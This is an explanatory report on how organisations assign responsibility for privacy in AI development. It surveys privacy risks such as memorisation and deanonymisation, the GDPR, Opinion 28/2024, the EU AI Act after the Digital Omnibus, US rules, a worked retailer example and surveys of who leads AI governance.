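# Responsibility for privacy in AI development: how organisations assign it and what practitioners know

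## What AI privacy risk is and who inside an organisation can affect it

AI privacy risk is the chance that building or using an AI system exposes, infers or misuses information about people. It affects customers who type into a chatbot and people who never use the product, such as someone whose photograph a company copied from the web to train a face-recognition model. The risk comes partly from what the technology can do and partly from how much personal data companies gather to make it work.

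People inside the organisation can change both when they choose the training data, pick the supplier, set the release date and decide how long to keep the logs. Privacy specialists, whose main job is privacy, make some of those choices. They include privacy lawyers, privacy engineers and data protection officers. Many other choices fall to practitioners in general, meaning anyone who designs, builds, deploys or manages an AI system as part of their job.

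### Five ways in which AI puts personal information at risk

A language model learns by adjusting numerical parameters to fit its training text, and it can later reproduce some of that text, which researchers call memorisation. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a known training passage and count a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises research which found that larger models memorise more, as do models whose training data contains more repetition. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that occur in the model's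 training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers checked the addresses against that data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always produce something that looks like one. The result shows that models can leak personal data through memorisation, but it doesn't estimate how much a current commercial product leaks.

A model can also infer things that nobody told it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to draft an email asking her manager for sick leave. She has described neither her job nor her health, yet the model can plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with the manager and something about her condition. Redacting names does not fully solve this, since the sensitive fact never appeared in the text. When the researchers showed 18 regular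 ChatGPT users inferences from their own chats, the users reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. In that small group, acceptance depended heavily on who would receive the information, which is a business decision.

Identification means linking data to a particular person, and AI has made it cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It cost $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they had shown little wish to hide, and the researchers expect most pseudonymous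 accounts to be considerably harder to identify.

Secondary use is the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one a company collected it for. Members of the dating site OkCupid uploaded photographs to meet people. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* that the AI company Clarifai used OkCupid images to build a service that estimates the age, sex and race of faces.

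Prompts and chat logs can leak however capable the model is. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) traced what the websites of 42 chatbot platforms sent to other companies. On 21 of them, outside trackers (scripts for purposes such as analytics or advertising) received the titles of conversations, and on nine they received users' prompts word for word. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), a cloud storage container of the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody has confirmed malicious access.

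### A taxonomy built from incidents

The OkCupid case is one of 321 incidents from which Lee and colleagues built a taxonomy of AI privacy risks. They started from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 classification of privacy harms, which predates modern AI and so gave them a baseline for seeing what AI had changed. The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, 364 of them with a privacy label. Two researchers reviewed all 364 and kept the 310 in which a product presented as AI had reached real users and put their privacy at risk. The team added 11 more from a random tenth of the cases without a privacy label.

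For each incident, the researchers asked whether AI had created the risk, worsened a risk that existed anyway, or made no real difference. They adapted Solove's categories to fit the cases and ended with twelve, several of which can apply to the same incident.

| Risk | Meaning | Incidents (of 321) | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's solitude in physical space | 160 | Worsens |
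| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording someone's activities | 150 | Worsens |
| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or control over, the use of their data | 149 | Worsens |
| Identification | Linking data to a person's identity | 124 | Creates new forms |
| Aggregation | Combining data about a person to infer more than they contain | 49 | Creates new forms |
| Disclosure | Revealing or improperly sharing people's data | 45 | Creates new forms and worsens |
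| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | 39 | Worsens |
| Phrenology/physiognomy | Inferring character, emotion or social attributes from face, voice or body | 27 | Creates a new category |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive data easier for many people to reach | 23 | Worsens |
| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about people | 20 | Creates new forms |
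| Exposure | Revealing intimate matters that people conceal | 17 | Creates new forms |
| Insecurity | Protecting stored data carelessly | 17 | Worsens |

AI created or worsened a risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, about 93%. But many incidents also involved ordinary bad practice. In 76 of the 149 exclusion cases, a company processed data covertly and AI did not meaningfully change the risk. Twelve of the 17 insecurity cases were security failures of a kind any online product can have.

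The categories are more reliable than the counts. Two coders agreed closely when they independently classified the same 65 incidents, and the database contained 13 of 15 incidents that the researchers had gathered elsewhere as a check. But the counts reflect what journalists had noticed by mid-2023, when chatbots had been in mass use for less than a year. Reporters can spot a camera on a university campus more easily than addresses memorised by a model, which may help explain why insecurity, the category that includes such memorisation, has the fewest incidents.

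Lee and colleagues also compared their list of twelve risks with existing technical protections. Differential privacy limits how much a model's output can depend on any one person's data, and federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. Both address only some of the risks. A team could use federated learning to train a classifier that claims to recognise criminals by their faces, but the product would be just as objectionable, and the effective protection would be not to build it.

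### Who makes the decisions, from idea to operation

Companies divide these decisions differently, and in a start-up one founder may make them all. In a larger firm, a product manager typically proposes the idea and decides what the product should do and for whom, and an executive approves the money. Together they decide whether the product will infer things about people and what data it will need. Google's messaging app Allo offered an AI assistant and automatic replies. End-to-end encryption would have hidden ordinary chats from Google, but Allo did not use it for them, so Google's models could process their contents. An Allo engineer could secure the servers, but could not hide the chats from Google without changing those features.

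Engineers and data scientists usually choose where a team's data comes from, and a lawyer may advise on whether the law and the data's original terms allow the use. Teams that trained on LAION-5B, a huge public dataset of images and captions, took on a privacy problem they had not created. The dataset contained references to a woman's private medical photographs, which she suspected someone had stolen from the files of her dead doctor. Managers decide who handles the raw data. The robot maker iRobot hired gig workers to label audio, photos and video from household robots, and some of them leaked sensitive pictures online.

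The next choice is whether to train a model or buy access to one. If a company trains its own, its engineers can remove repeated passages, filter out personal details and test what the model has memorised. If it buys access, the supplier makes many of these choices, along with decisions about logging and storage. The product manager may want the cheapest service, but the security chief, the executive in charge of protecting systems and data, has to judge whether it is safe. A supplier's written promises are weak evidence of safety. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports a test in which the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password. Each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it showed where it had leaked. Moore found three providers with breaches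 they did not know about, resellers that logged prompts, and privacy settings that had no effect. The buyer may still be responsible for the result, since European law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor acting on its behalf.

At release, the executive who wants a launch date becomes involved, and some companies require the product to pass an internal privacy review first. The trackers that Bekos and colleagues found were scripts that the platforms had built into their own websites. Adding such scripts is a job for web developers and, often, marketing staff, who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI. Releasing data is also risky. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the transcripts, it appeared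 to identify nine of the scientists, although the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

Once the product is running, the security chief oversees storage and access, and engineers decide what the logs record. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the exposed files included business documents as well as private chats, so the safety of a customer's secrets may depend on a supplier's storage settings. Data also accumulates as the product runs, and companies can find new uses for it. In 22 of the 39 secondary-use incidents in the taxonomy, companies had built further features or capabilities from personal data they already held. Each of these additions is a new product idea, and it may never go through the checks that the first one did.

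Privacy by design is the principle that an organisation should build privacy protection into a product from the start instead of adding it at the end. This matters because, as the Allo example shows, early choices narrow later ones. *Privacy in the Age of AI*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM from the research group behind the taxonomy, calls the principle a useful rallying call for regulators but not a practical blueprint for daily work. The article argues for worksheets and tools that make teams compare a feature's usefulness with its intrusiveness. In one earlier experiment, people liked the idea of restricting Facebook posts to "friends who like pizza" until they saw the data processing it would require, which most then thought the feature didn't justify.

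### Having a task and being accountable for it

A single AI product can involve several departments. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, describes a lending system in which technology teams run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers manage liability, a data governance team oversees the datasets and operational managers act on the results. The example shows that a company can assign every task and still leave it unclear who is responsible for the whole system. Frimpong suspects that regulation makes this problem worse, because companies respond by adding committees without giving anyone clearer authority, but the paper does not test this hypothesis.

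Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, either formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as public embarrassment. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his definition also applies to companies. Suppose a firm makes an engineer responsible for deleting old chat logs. The engineer is accountable for that task only if they must explain to, say, a review board why any old logs remain, and the board can reject the explanation and impose consequences.

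By the same test, publishing a privacy report is not enough, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the conduct. Giving orders is not enough either, because a manager can control staff closely without ever asking them to justify a decision.

Large organisations create a further difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision, and so many leave before its effects appear, that an outsider struggles to say who was responsible. A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a single body, by making the person at the top answer for everyone, by holding any member answerable for the whole, or by judging each individual on their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest. For a regulator the first is much simpler, since it avoids the search for a culprit, but a fine on the company does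 not by itself tell the product manager or the security chief what to do differently. (Frimpong cites Bovens for the view that responsibility can be clearly allocated within a hierarchy; Bovens was a good deal less confident than that.)

### Awareness, motivation and ability

Even a practitioner with a clear duty may not act on it. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why people ignore expert advice on security and privacy, and groups the reasons into three barriers. Awareness means knowing about a threat and the measures against it. Motivation is the willingness to take those measures despite their drawbacks. Ability is knowing when, why and how to carry them out effectively. An engineer may not realise that a model trained on support tickets can repeat them. Another may realise it but skip testing to meet a deadline,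 and a third may be willing to test the model but not know how.

*More than Usability* (Buckmann, Nold and colleagues, 2025) lists several factors that affect each barrier, including media exposure and warnings for awareness, social norms and perceived advantage for motivation, and the system's usability for ability. Das and colleagues found relatively few remedies that address all three barriers together, and argue that such remedies would probably work better. Training, for example, will not do much for people who already know the risk but have no time to deal with it.

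The framework from Das and colleagues describes how ordinary users decide whether to do things like install an update or turn on two-factor authentication. *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied it in interviews with 35 AI practitioners. This is reasonable, but the framework fits practitioners imperfectly. Das and colleagues dealt mainly with threats from outsiders and often assumed that users could trust the company providing the service, whereas practitioners work inside that company and its plans may be the threat. Their idea of ability also leaves out authority, so it doesn't account for an engineer who knows the risk, wants to fix it and has the skill to do so, but has no power to delay the launch.

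## Laws and standards: what organisations must assign, assess and document

European law places almost all privacy duties on the organisation and lets it choose which employees carry them out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, names only one internal role, the data protection officer, who advises and checks compliance but does not make the decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, mostly follows the same pattern. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but California's rules go further than Europe's in specifying who in a company must approve a risk assessment.

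### What the GDPR requires of the organisation

Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the controller must follow the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Those principles include having a legal basis for using personal data, collecting no more than necessary and not reusing data for incompatible purposes. A company that trains a model on lawfully collected support tickets can still breach the accountability principle if it cannot show a regulator where the tickets came from. In Bovens's terms, the company is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The engineer who assembled the tickets is not answerable to anyone under this rule unless the company sets up its own forum.

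Article 25 of the GDPR makes privacy by design a legal duty. The controller must build in safeguards when it decides how to process data, and must keep them working afterwards, taking account of the available technology, the cost and the risks. The duty does not apply to a firm that only makes software for others, though the regulation's preamble encourages such firms to consider data protection. A company that buys a model is therefore responsible for design choices it did not make and may be unable to inspect.

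Article 28 fills part of this gap by requiring a written contract between controller and processor. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, secure the data, get permission before using subcontractors, help the controller answer people's requests about their data, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the processor decides for itself what the data is for, the law treats it as a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties.

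Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to carry out a privacy impact assessment (a "data protection impact assessment" in the GDPR's terms) before using data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures against them. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people affected where appropriate. If the risk would stay high despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. Article 35 does not specify which employee writes the assessment, who signs it or who may stop a project because of it.

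### The data protection officer

The GDPR requires a data protection officer only in public authorities and in organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale, so many organisations do not need one. National law can extend the requirement. Germany, for example, used to require an officer in any firm where at least ten people regularly handled personal data by automated means.

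Under Article 39, the officer advises the organisation and its staff, monitors compliance, advises on impact assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. Monitoring includes looking at how the organisation has assigned responsibilities and trained its staff. The officer therefore checks whether someone is responsible for, say, deleting chat logs, but does not take on that responsibility.

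Article 38 protects the officer's independence. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. But management can reject the officer's advice, and the officer has no power to delay a launch.

A data protection officer may hold another post, but the employer must ensure that it creates no conflict of interests. The leading case is *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. FC, an employee of X-FAB, chaired its works council, the body that represents staff, and in 2015 also became data protection officer for X-FAB and other companies in its group. In December 2017, at the request of a regional data protection authority, the companies removed FC from that role. They repeated the dismissal in May 2018, once the GDPR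 applied. FC sued and won in two German courts, and X-FAB appealed to the Federal Labour Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

The CJEU ruled that Germany could protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, by allowing dismissal only for "just cause", as long as this did not prevent the dismissal of an officer who lacked the necessary skills or could not act independently because of a conflict of interests. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* quotes the court as saying that a conflict may exist where the officer's other duties would result in "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts must apply this test case by case and, according to Hunton's *CJEU clarifies rules on conflict of interest in relation to DPO role*, consider all the relevant circumstances, including how the organisation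 is structured. The Federal Labour Court then ruled in June 2023 that a works council chair cannot normally serve as data protection officer.

*Two hats, many clashes?*, by the law firm Matheson, gives chief operating officer and chief technology officer as common examples of second jobs that conflict with the data protection officer's role. Head of AI governance is a harder case, and a pressing one, because companies often give AI governance to their existing privacy staff. Whether the roles conflict depends on the person's duties, not the job title. A data protection officer can safely train staff, comment on assessments, advise an AI committee as a member and tell the board that a project is unlawful. An officer who chooses which customer data a model will learn from, or gives final approval to a new use of it, is deciding on objectives and methods and must then check those same decisions.

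The ruling gives little guidance on tasks that fall between these, such as writing the company's AI policy or holding a veto. An officer who vetoes something unlawful seems to be monitoring, but one who uses a veto to choose between two lawful designs seems to be managing. The safest arrangement is for the officer to advise in writing and for someone else to decide and sign.

### Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

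The GDPR does not mention AI models, so regulators have had to work out how it applies to them. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked four questions of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators. The EDPB answered that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Opinion is addressed to regulators, but a company can expect its regulator to follow it because the EDPB can issue a binding decision against a regulator that does not.

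The Irish authority asked whether a trained model itself can contain personal data, and the EDPB answered that it can. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the training data from it or that ordinary queries would reveal such data, even by accident. The regulator must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A company that claims its model is anonymous needs documents to support the claim, such as records of how it filtered the training data and how well the model resisted attacks. The results of engineers' memorisation tests are therefore legal evidence, so someone has to commission the tests and keep the results.

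The questions on "legitimate interest" matter to any company that wants to train on data without asking for consent. To rely on this legal basis, a company must identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive alternative. It must also show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh its own, which depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. A sentence in a privacy policy does not prove that they expected their data to be used to train a model.

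Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. Measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards. The EDPB also tells regulators to consider whether the company involved its data protection officer.

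The last question was what happens if the original training was unlawful, for example because the developer had no legal basis for using personal data. If some of that data remains in the model and the same developer operates it, the regulator decides case by case how far the original fault affects the later use. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it and the original fault should not affect later processing, although the regulator can still punish the developer for the training.

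The important case for most businesses is when one company deploys a model that another developed and that still contains personal data. The deploying company is also a controller and must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. Regulators should ask whether it made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer had trained the model lawfully. The EDPB mentions checking where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk that the deployment creates for the people in the training data. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to declare that they comply with data protection law. A regulator may take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

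This standard is workable but vague. A buyer can search for published decisions and ask the supplier where the data came from, but it usually cannot inspect the training set. The Opinion does not say whether a supplier's general assurance is enough when no regulator has investigated the model. Even a customer that checked carefully could lose the model on which it built its product, because regulators can order the developer to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or even the model. Before doing so, they weigh whether erasure is proportionate and whether retraining would solve the problem.

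### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place and adds duties for two main kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for its work. One company can be both. These roles do not match the GDPR's roles of controller and processor, so an organisation has to work out its role under each law separately.

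The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these duties and postponed others. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a wider package from November 2025 in which the European Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR, but the July regulation expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

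Article 4's duty on AI literacy already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and under the new text they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Legislators cited the burden on smaller firms as the reason for the change. Providers and deployers must still take account of people's existing knowledge and of those on whom they will use the system. A company that offers a sensible course has probably complied even if some staff learn little from it, so the article is weak support for anyone who wants engineers to have a tested knowledge of privacy risks.

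Article 26 sets more demanding requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and use the provider's information in its privacy impact assessment where the GDPR requires one. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Privacy law otherwise leaves the organisation to decide what authority to give people. Article 26 requires authority only for overseeing a running system, not for deciding whether to launch it.

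The omnibus postponed Article 26 without changing it. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes their design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

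Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authority that supervises the AI market. This duty has also moved to December 2027. The omnibus lets a deployer refer to its privacy impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. A privacy assessment may not deal with discrimination or access to services, which the deployer must still cover.

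In December 2026, a deployer's main duty to assess risks to people in advance comes from the GDPR. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mostly gained time. Raposo objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also holds for those who want more protection. The delay did have a practical cause, since the standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

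Two further changes affect privacy work. A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. Anyone using it must limit access to the data, delete the data afterwards and record why other data would not do. Under the revised Article 25, a customer that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original supplier must hand over documentation and give technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may use its system in that way.

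The AI Act's rules for providers deal more directly with a company's internal organisation. From December 2027 at the earliest, a provider of high-risk systems will need an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which providers can choose to sign, is more specific. Signatories with the most capable models must allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The scheme covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from very capable models, and not everyday privacy risks. But it separates the person who owns a risk from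 the person who checks it, which the GDPR does only through the data protection officer.

### The United States and voluntary standards

In the United States, an organisation's duties depend on its industry and on where its customers live. The federal health privacy rule requires hospitals and health insurers to appoint a privacy official. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of which resemble Virginia's of 2021. Virginia's law uses the terms controller and processor, requires a contract between them, gives people a right to have data deleted, and makes controllers assess activities such as targeted advertising and the processing of sensitive data. It does not require an independent data protection officer. Minnesota's law does not either, but it requires controllers to keep a written description of their privacy policies that names the chief privacy officer or whoever else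 directs those policies.

California's regulations, in effect since January 2026, are the most precise about who must be involved. A business covered by the state's privacy law must assess risks before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses personal information to train certain technologies, including systems that make significant decisions about people and systems that recognise faces or emotions. Employees whose work involves the processing must take part. Someone with authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the report must give that person's name and position. A member of the executive team must later confirm to the state's privacy regulator, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out its assessments. The first confirmations are due in April 2028. The GDPR applies to more kinds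 of AI training, but has no such rule on who must approve an assessment.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes two voluntary frameworks. The NIST Privacy Framework (2020) sorts privacy work into five functions: identifying risks, governing, controlling data, communicating and protecting. Under governing, an organisation establishes privacy roles for its workforce and aligns them with those of outside partners. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation following it documents who is responsible for AI risks, trains those people, and has executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks. Under "measure", it also examines and documents the system's privacy risk. Neither framework assigns tasks to particular jobs or has its own enforcer. They become binding only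 when a contract or law refers to them.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is also voluntary, but a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The standard describes a management system for AI, which is a set of policies and routines that the organisation runs and keeps improving. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities, and give someone the authority to report to it on how the management system is performing. The organisation must assess and treat AI risks, assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists controls on matters such as data sources, ways for staff to report concerns and the division of responsibility with suppliers. The organisation must justify any controls it leaves out.

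ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger than the GDPR on internal organisation, because an auditor can ask to see who holds each role. But a certificate covers the management system, and does not prove that a particular model leaks nothing or that a company had a legal basis for its training data. It also does not give a company the presumption of compliance that the AI Act grants to those that follow Europe's official "harmonised" standards.

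### Worked example: a retailer adapts a language model

Suppose a European clothing retailer has three years of customer service chats. It licenses a language model from a supplier and wants to train the model further on those chats so that it can answer customers in the retailer's style. The supplier will do the training and host the model on its own computers. The table shows who would normally hold each GDPR role.

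| Step | Controller | Processor | Who must assess | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier trains the original model | Supplier | Any contractors it uses | Supplier | Whether the model is anonymous |
| Customers chat with the retailer | Retailer | Company that runs the chat software | Retailer | How long the retailer needs to keep the chats |
| Retailer has the model adapted to the chats | Retailer | Supplier, if it only follows instructions | Retailer | Whether the risk is high enough for a full impact assessment |
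| Supplier also uses the chats to improve its other products | Supplier, perhaps jointly with the retailer | None for this use | Supplier for its use, retailer for sharing the chats | Whether the two are joint controllers |
| Adapted model answers customers | Retailer | Supplier, as host | Retailer | Who is responsible for personal data left in the original model |

The retailer's most important decision is to reuse customer chats to train a model. Customers wrote about late parcels and wrong sizes to get help, so training is a secondary use. The retailer has to find a legal basis and show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, or ask for consent. It must also tell customers about the new use. If it relies on legitimate interest, it should consider removing names, order numbers and addresses first, since the model can learn to answer refund requests politely without them. Some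 customers will have mentioned a pregnancy or an illness to explain a return, and this health data needs a stricter legal basis.

The GDPR does not list adapting a language model among its examples of high risk, so whether this project needs a full privacy impact assessment is a matter of judgement. European regulators treat new technology, large scale and sensitive data as warning signs, and this project has all three, so the retailer would be wise to carry one out. The product manager and the engineers know the facts, the data protection officer advises, and the retailer as a company is responsible.

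No European rule specifies who must sign. The officer should not sign, because approving the project would come close to determining its objectives. The executive who wants the chat tool and controls its budget is a better choice, and would sign with the officer's written advice attached. If the retailer also had customers in California and the chats contained sensitive information, the state's rules could require it to name the person who approved the assessment.

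Whether the supplier is a processor or a controller depends on its contract and its behaviour. If it adapts the model on the retailer's instructions and then deletes the chats, it is a processor. If its standard terms let it use customers' data to improve its products, it is a controller for that use, and the retailer has shared its customers' chats for the supplier's own purposes. Somebody at the retailer must check the terms for this before anyone uploads any chats, but in many companies the person who accepts them is an engineer working to a deadline.

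The retailer must also ask how the supplier trained the original model. Privacy-Web's *Hoe verhoudt de AVG zich tot AI-toepassingen*, a Dutch commentary on Opinion 28/2024, discusses a nearly identical case, a web shop with a chatbot based on ChatGPT, and concludes that the shop would do well to look into the developer beforehand. However, the Opinion describes a company that acquires a model and "processes the personal data by itself", whereas this retailer only sends questions to a model on the supplier's computers. The retailer is clearly the controller for what its customers type, but it is much less clear whether it is also a controller for a stranger's email address in the model's parameters. The EDPB says only that regulators must establish each party's role from the facts.

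Suppose a customer asks the retailer to delete all her data. The retailer must answer, normally within a month. It cannot refer her to the supplier instead, because the supplier is a processor and only has to help. The retailer can keep records the law requires, such as invoices. If her grounds are valid, it deletes her chats, has the chat software company do the same, and has the supplier remove her data from any stored copy of the training set. A competent company can do this if it knows where the copies are.

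The adapted model is a harder case. If tests show that nobody could realistically extract her data from it, the model is anonymous with respect to the chats and there is nothing to delete. If the tests don't show this, her right covers the model as well. The retailer could have the supplier adapt a fresh copy without her chats, which is feasible once but expensive to repeat for every request. It could instead collect requests and retrain every few months, or block her details with an output filter. The EDPB lists as possible safeguards both filters and "unlearning" techniques, which try to remove particular data from a trained model, but it does not say that any of them counts as erasure. If the original model also learned her name from the web, the supplier is responsible for handling her request for that data, unless the two companies are joint controllers, in which case she can approach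 either.

The AI Act adds few duties as long as the retailer's chatbot only answers questions about orders. The high-risk uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes, such as recruitment and access to essential services, do not include ordinary customer service. The provider must make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, under transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The retailer is probably the provider if it launches the chatbot under its own name. It must also support the AI literacy of the staff who work with the chatbot.

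A new feature could change the retailer's legal duties. If the retailer used the model to rate its customer service staff, it would be using AI to manage workers, and the duties for high-risk systems would apply from December 2027. If it used the model to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would also need a fundamental rights assessment. In both cases the retailer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and need technical documents that the supplier may have refused in advance to hand over. A product manager could quickly propose either feature, and no European rule specifies which employee must notice that the company's duties have changed.

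## Surveys and job advertisements: who holds responsibility for privacy in AI

The law leaves companies some freedom in assigning responsibility, and they use it in very different ways. Some put their privacy department in charge of AI governance, meaning the roles, rules and procedures by which an organisation oversees its AI systems. Others choose the legal department, IT or a chief AI officer. Roughly one security chief in six reports that no single executive is accountable for AI governance. Many employers also add AI duties to existing privacy jobs, although privacy teams already report having too few staff and too little money.

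These findings come from three professional surveys and one academic study of job advertisements. The surveys' publishers all have a commercial interest in the professions they survey, and the respondents were self-selected. The percentages therefore describe the respondents more reliably than they describe companies in general.

### Which department or executive leads

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people from 45 countries and territories about how their employers govern AI. The IAPP is a membership body that sells training and certificates. Its partner on the report, Credo AI, sells AI governance software.

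Privacy departments had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of the respondents' organisations, and legal and compliance departments at another 22%. IT led at 17%, data governance at 10%, a separate ethics and compliance department at 6% and security at 5%. Very few organisations had a department that dealt only with AI governance. The leading department rarely worked alone. When IAPP asked which departments would take on more AI governance work, 57% of respondents named privacy, 55% legal and compliance, 53% security and 52% IT.

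The advertising trade publication AdExchanger reported that 67% of companies give their privacy department primary responsibility for AI governance, three times the share in IAPP's report. The number seems to come from a different finding. Among respondents whose privacy department led AI governance, 67% were at least somewhat confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act.

IAPP treats that confidence as a reason to put privacy departments in charge, since only 52% of all respondents, and 36% of those whose IT department led, were equally confident. This is weak evidence because respondents were predicting how their employers would cope with an act that had not yet entered into force. A privacy association's survey is also likely to reach many people who were rating their own department. The type of company matters too. Confidence was highest, at 74%, where ethics and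 compliance led, but those organisations averaged 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 across the sample, and at most about 40 respondents worked in one.

Security chiefs give a different picture. IANS, which sells research and advice on security, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives, surveyed more than 1,400 security chiefs and staff in 2025 and 2026. Only the 514 security chiefs answered the questions about AI (Hinton, 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*). The table shows which executive they said had primary accountability for AI governance. The chief information officer runs a company's IT.

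| Company's annual revenue | Security chiefs who answered | Security chief accountable | Chief information officer accountable | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | Security chief |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Chief information officer |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

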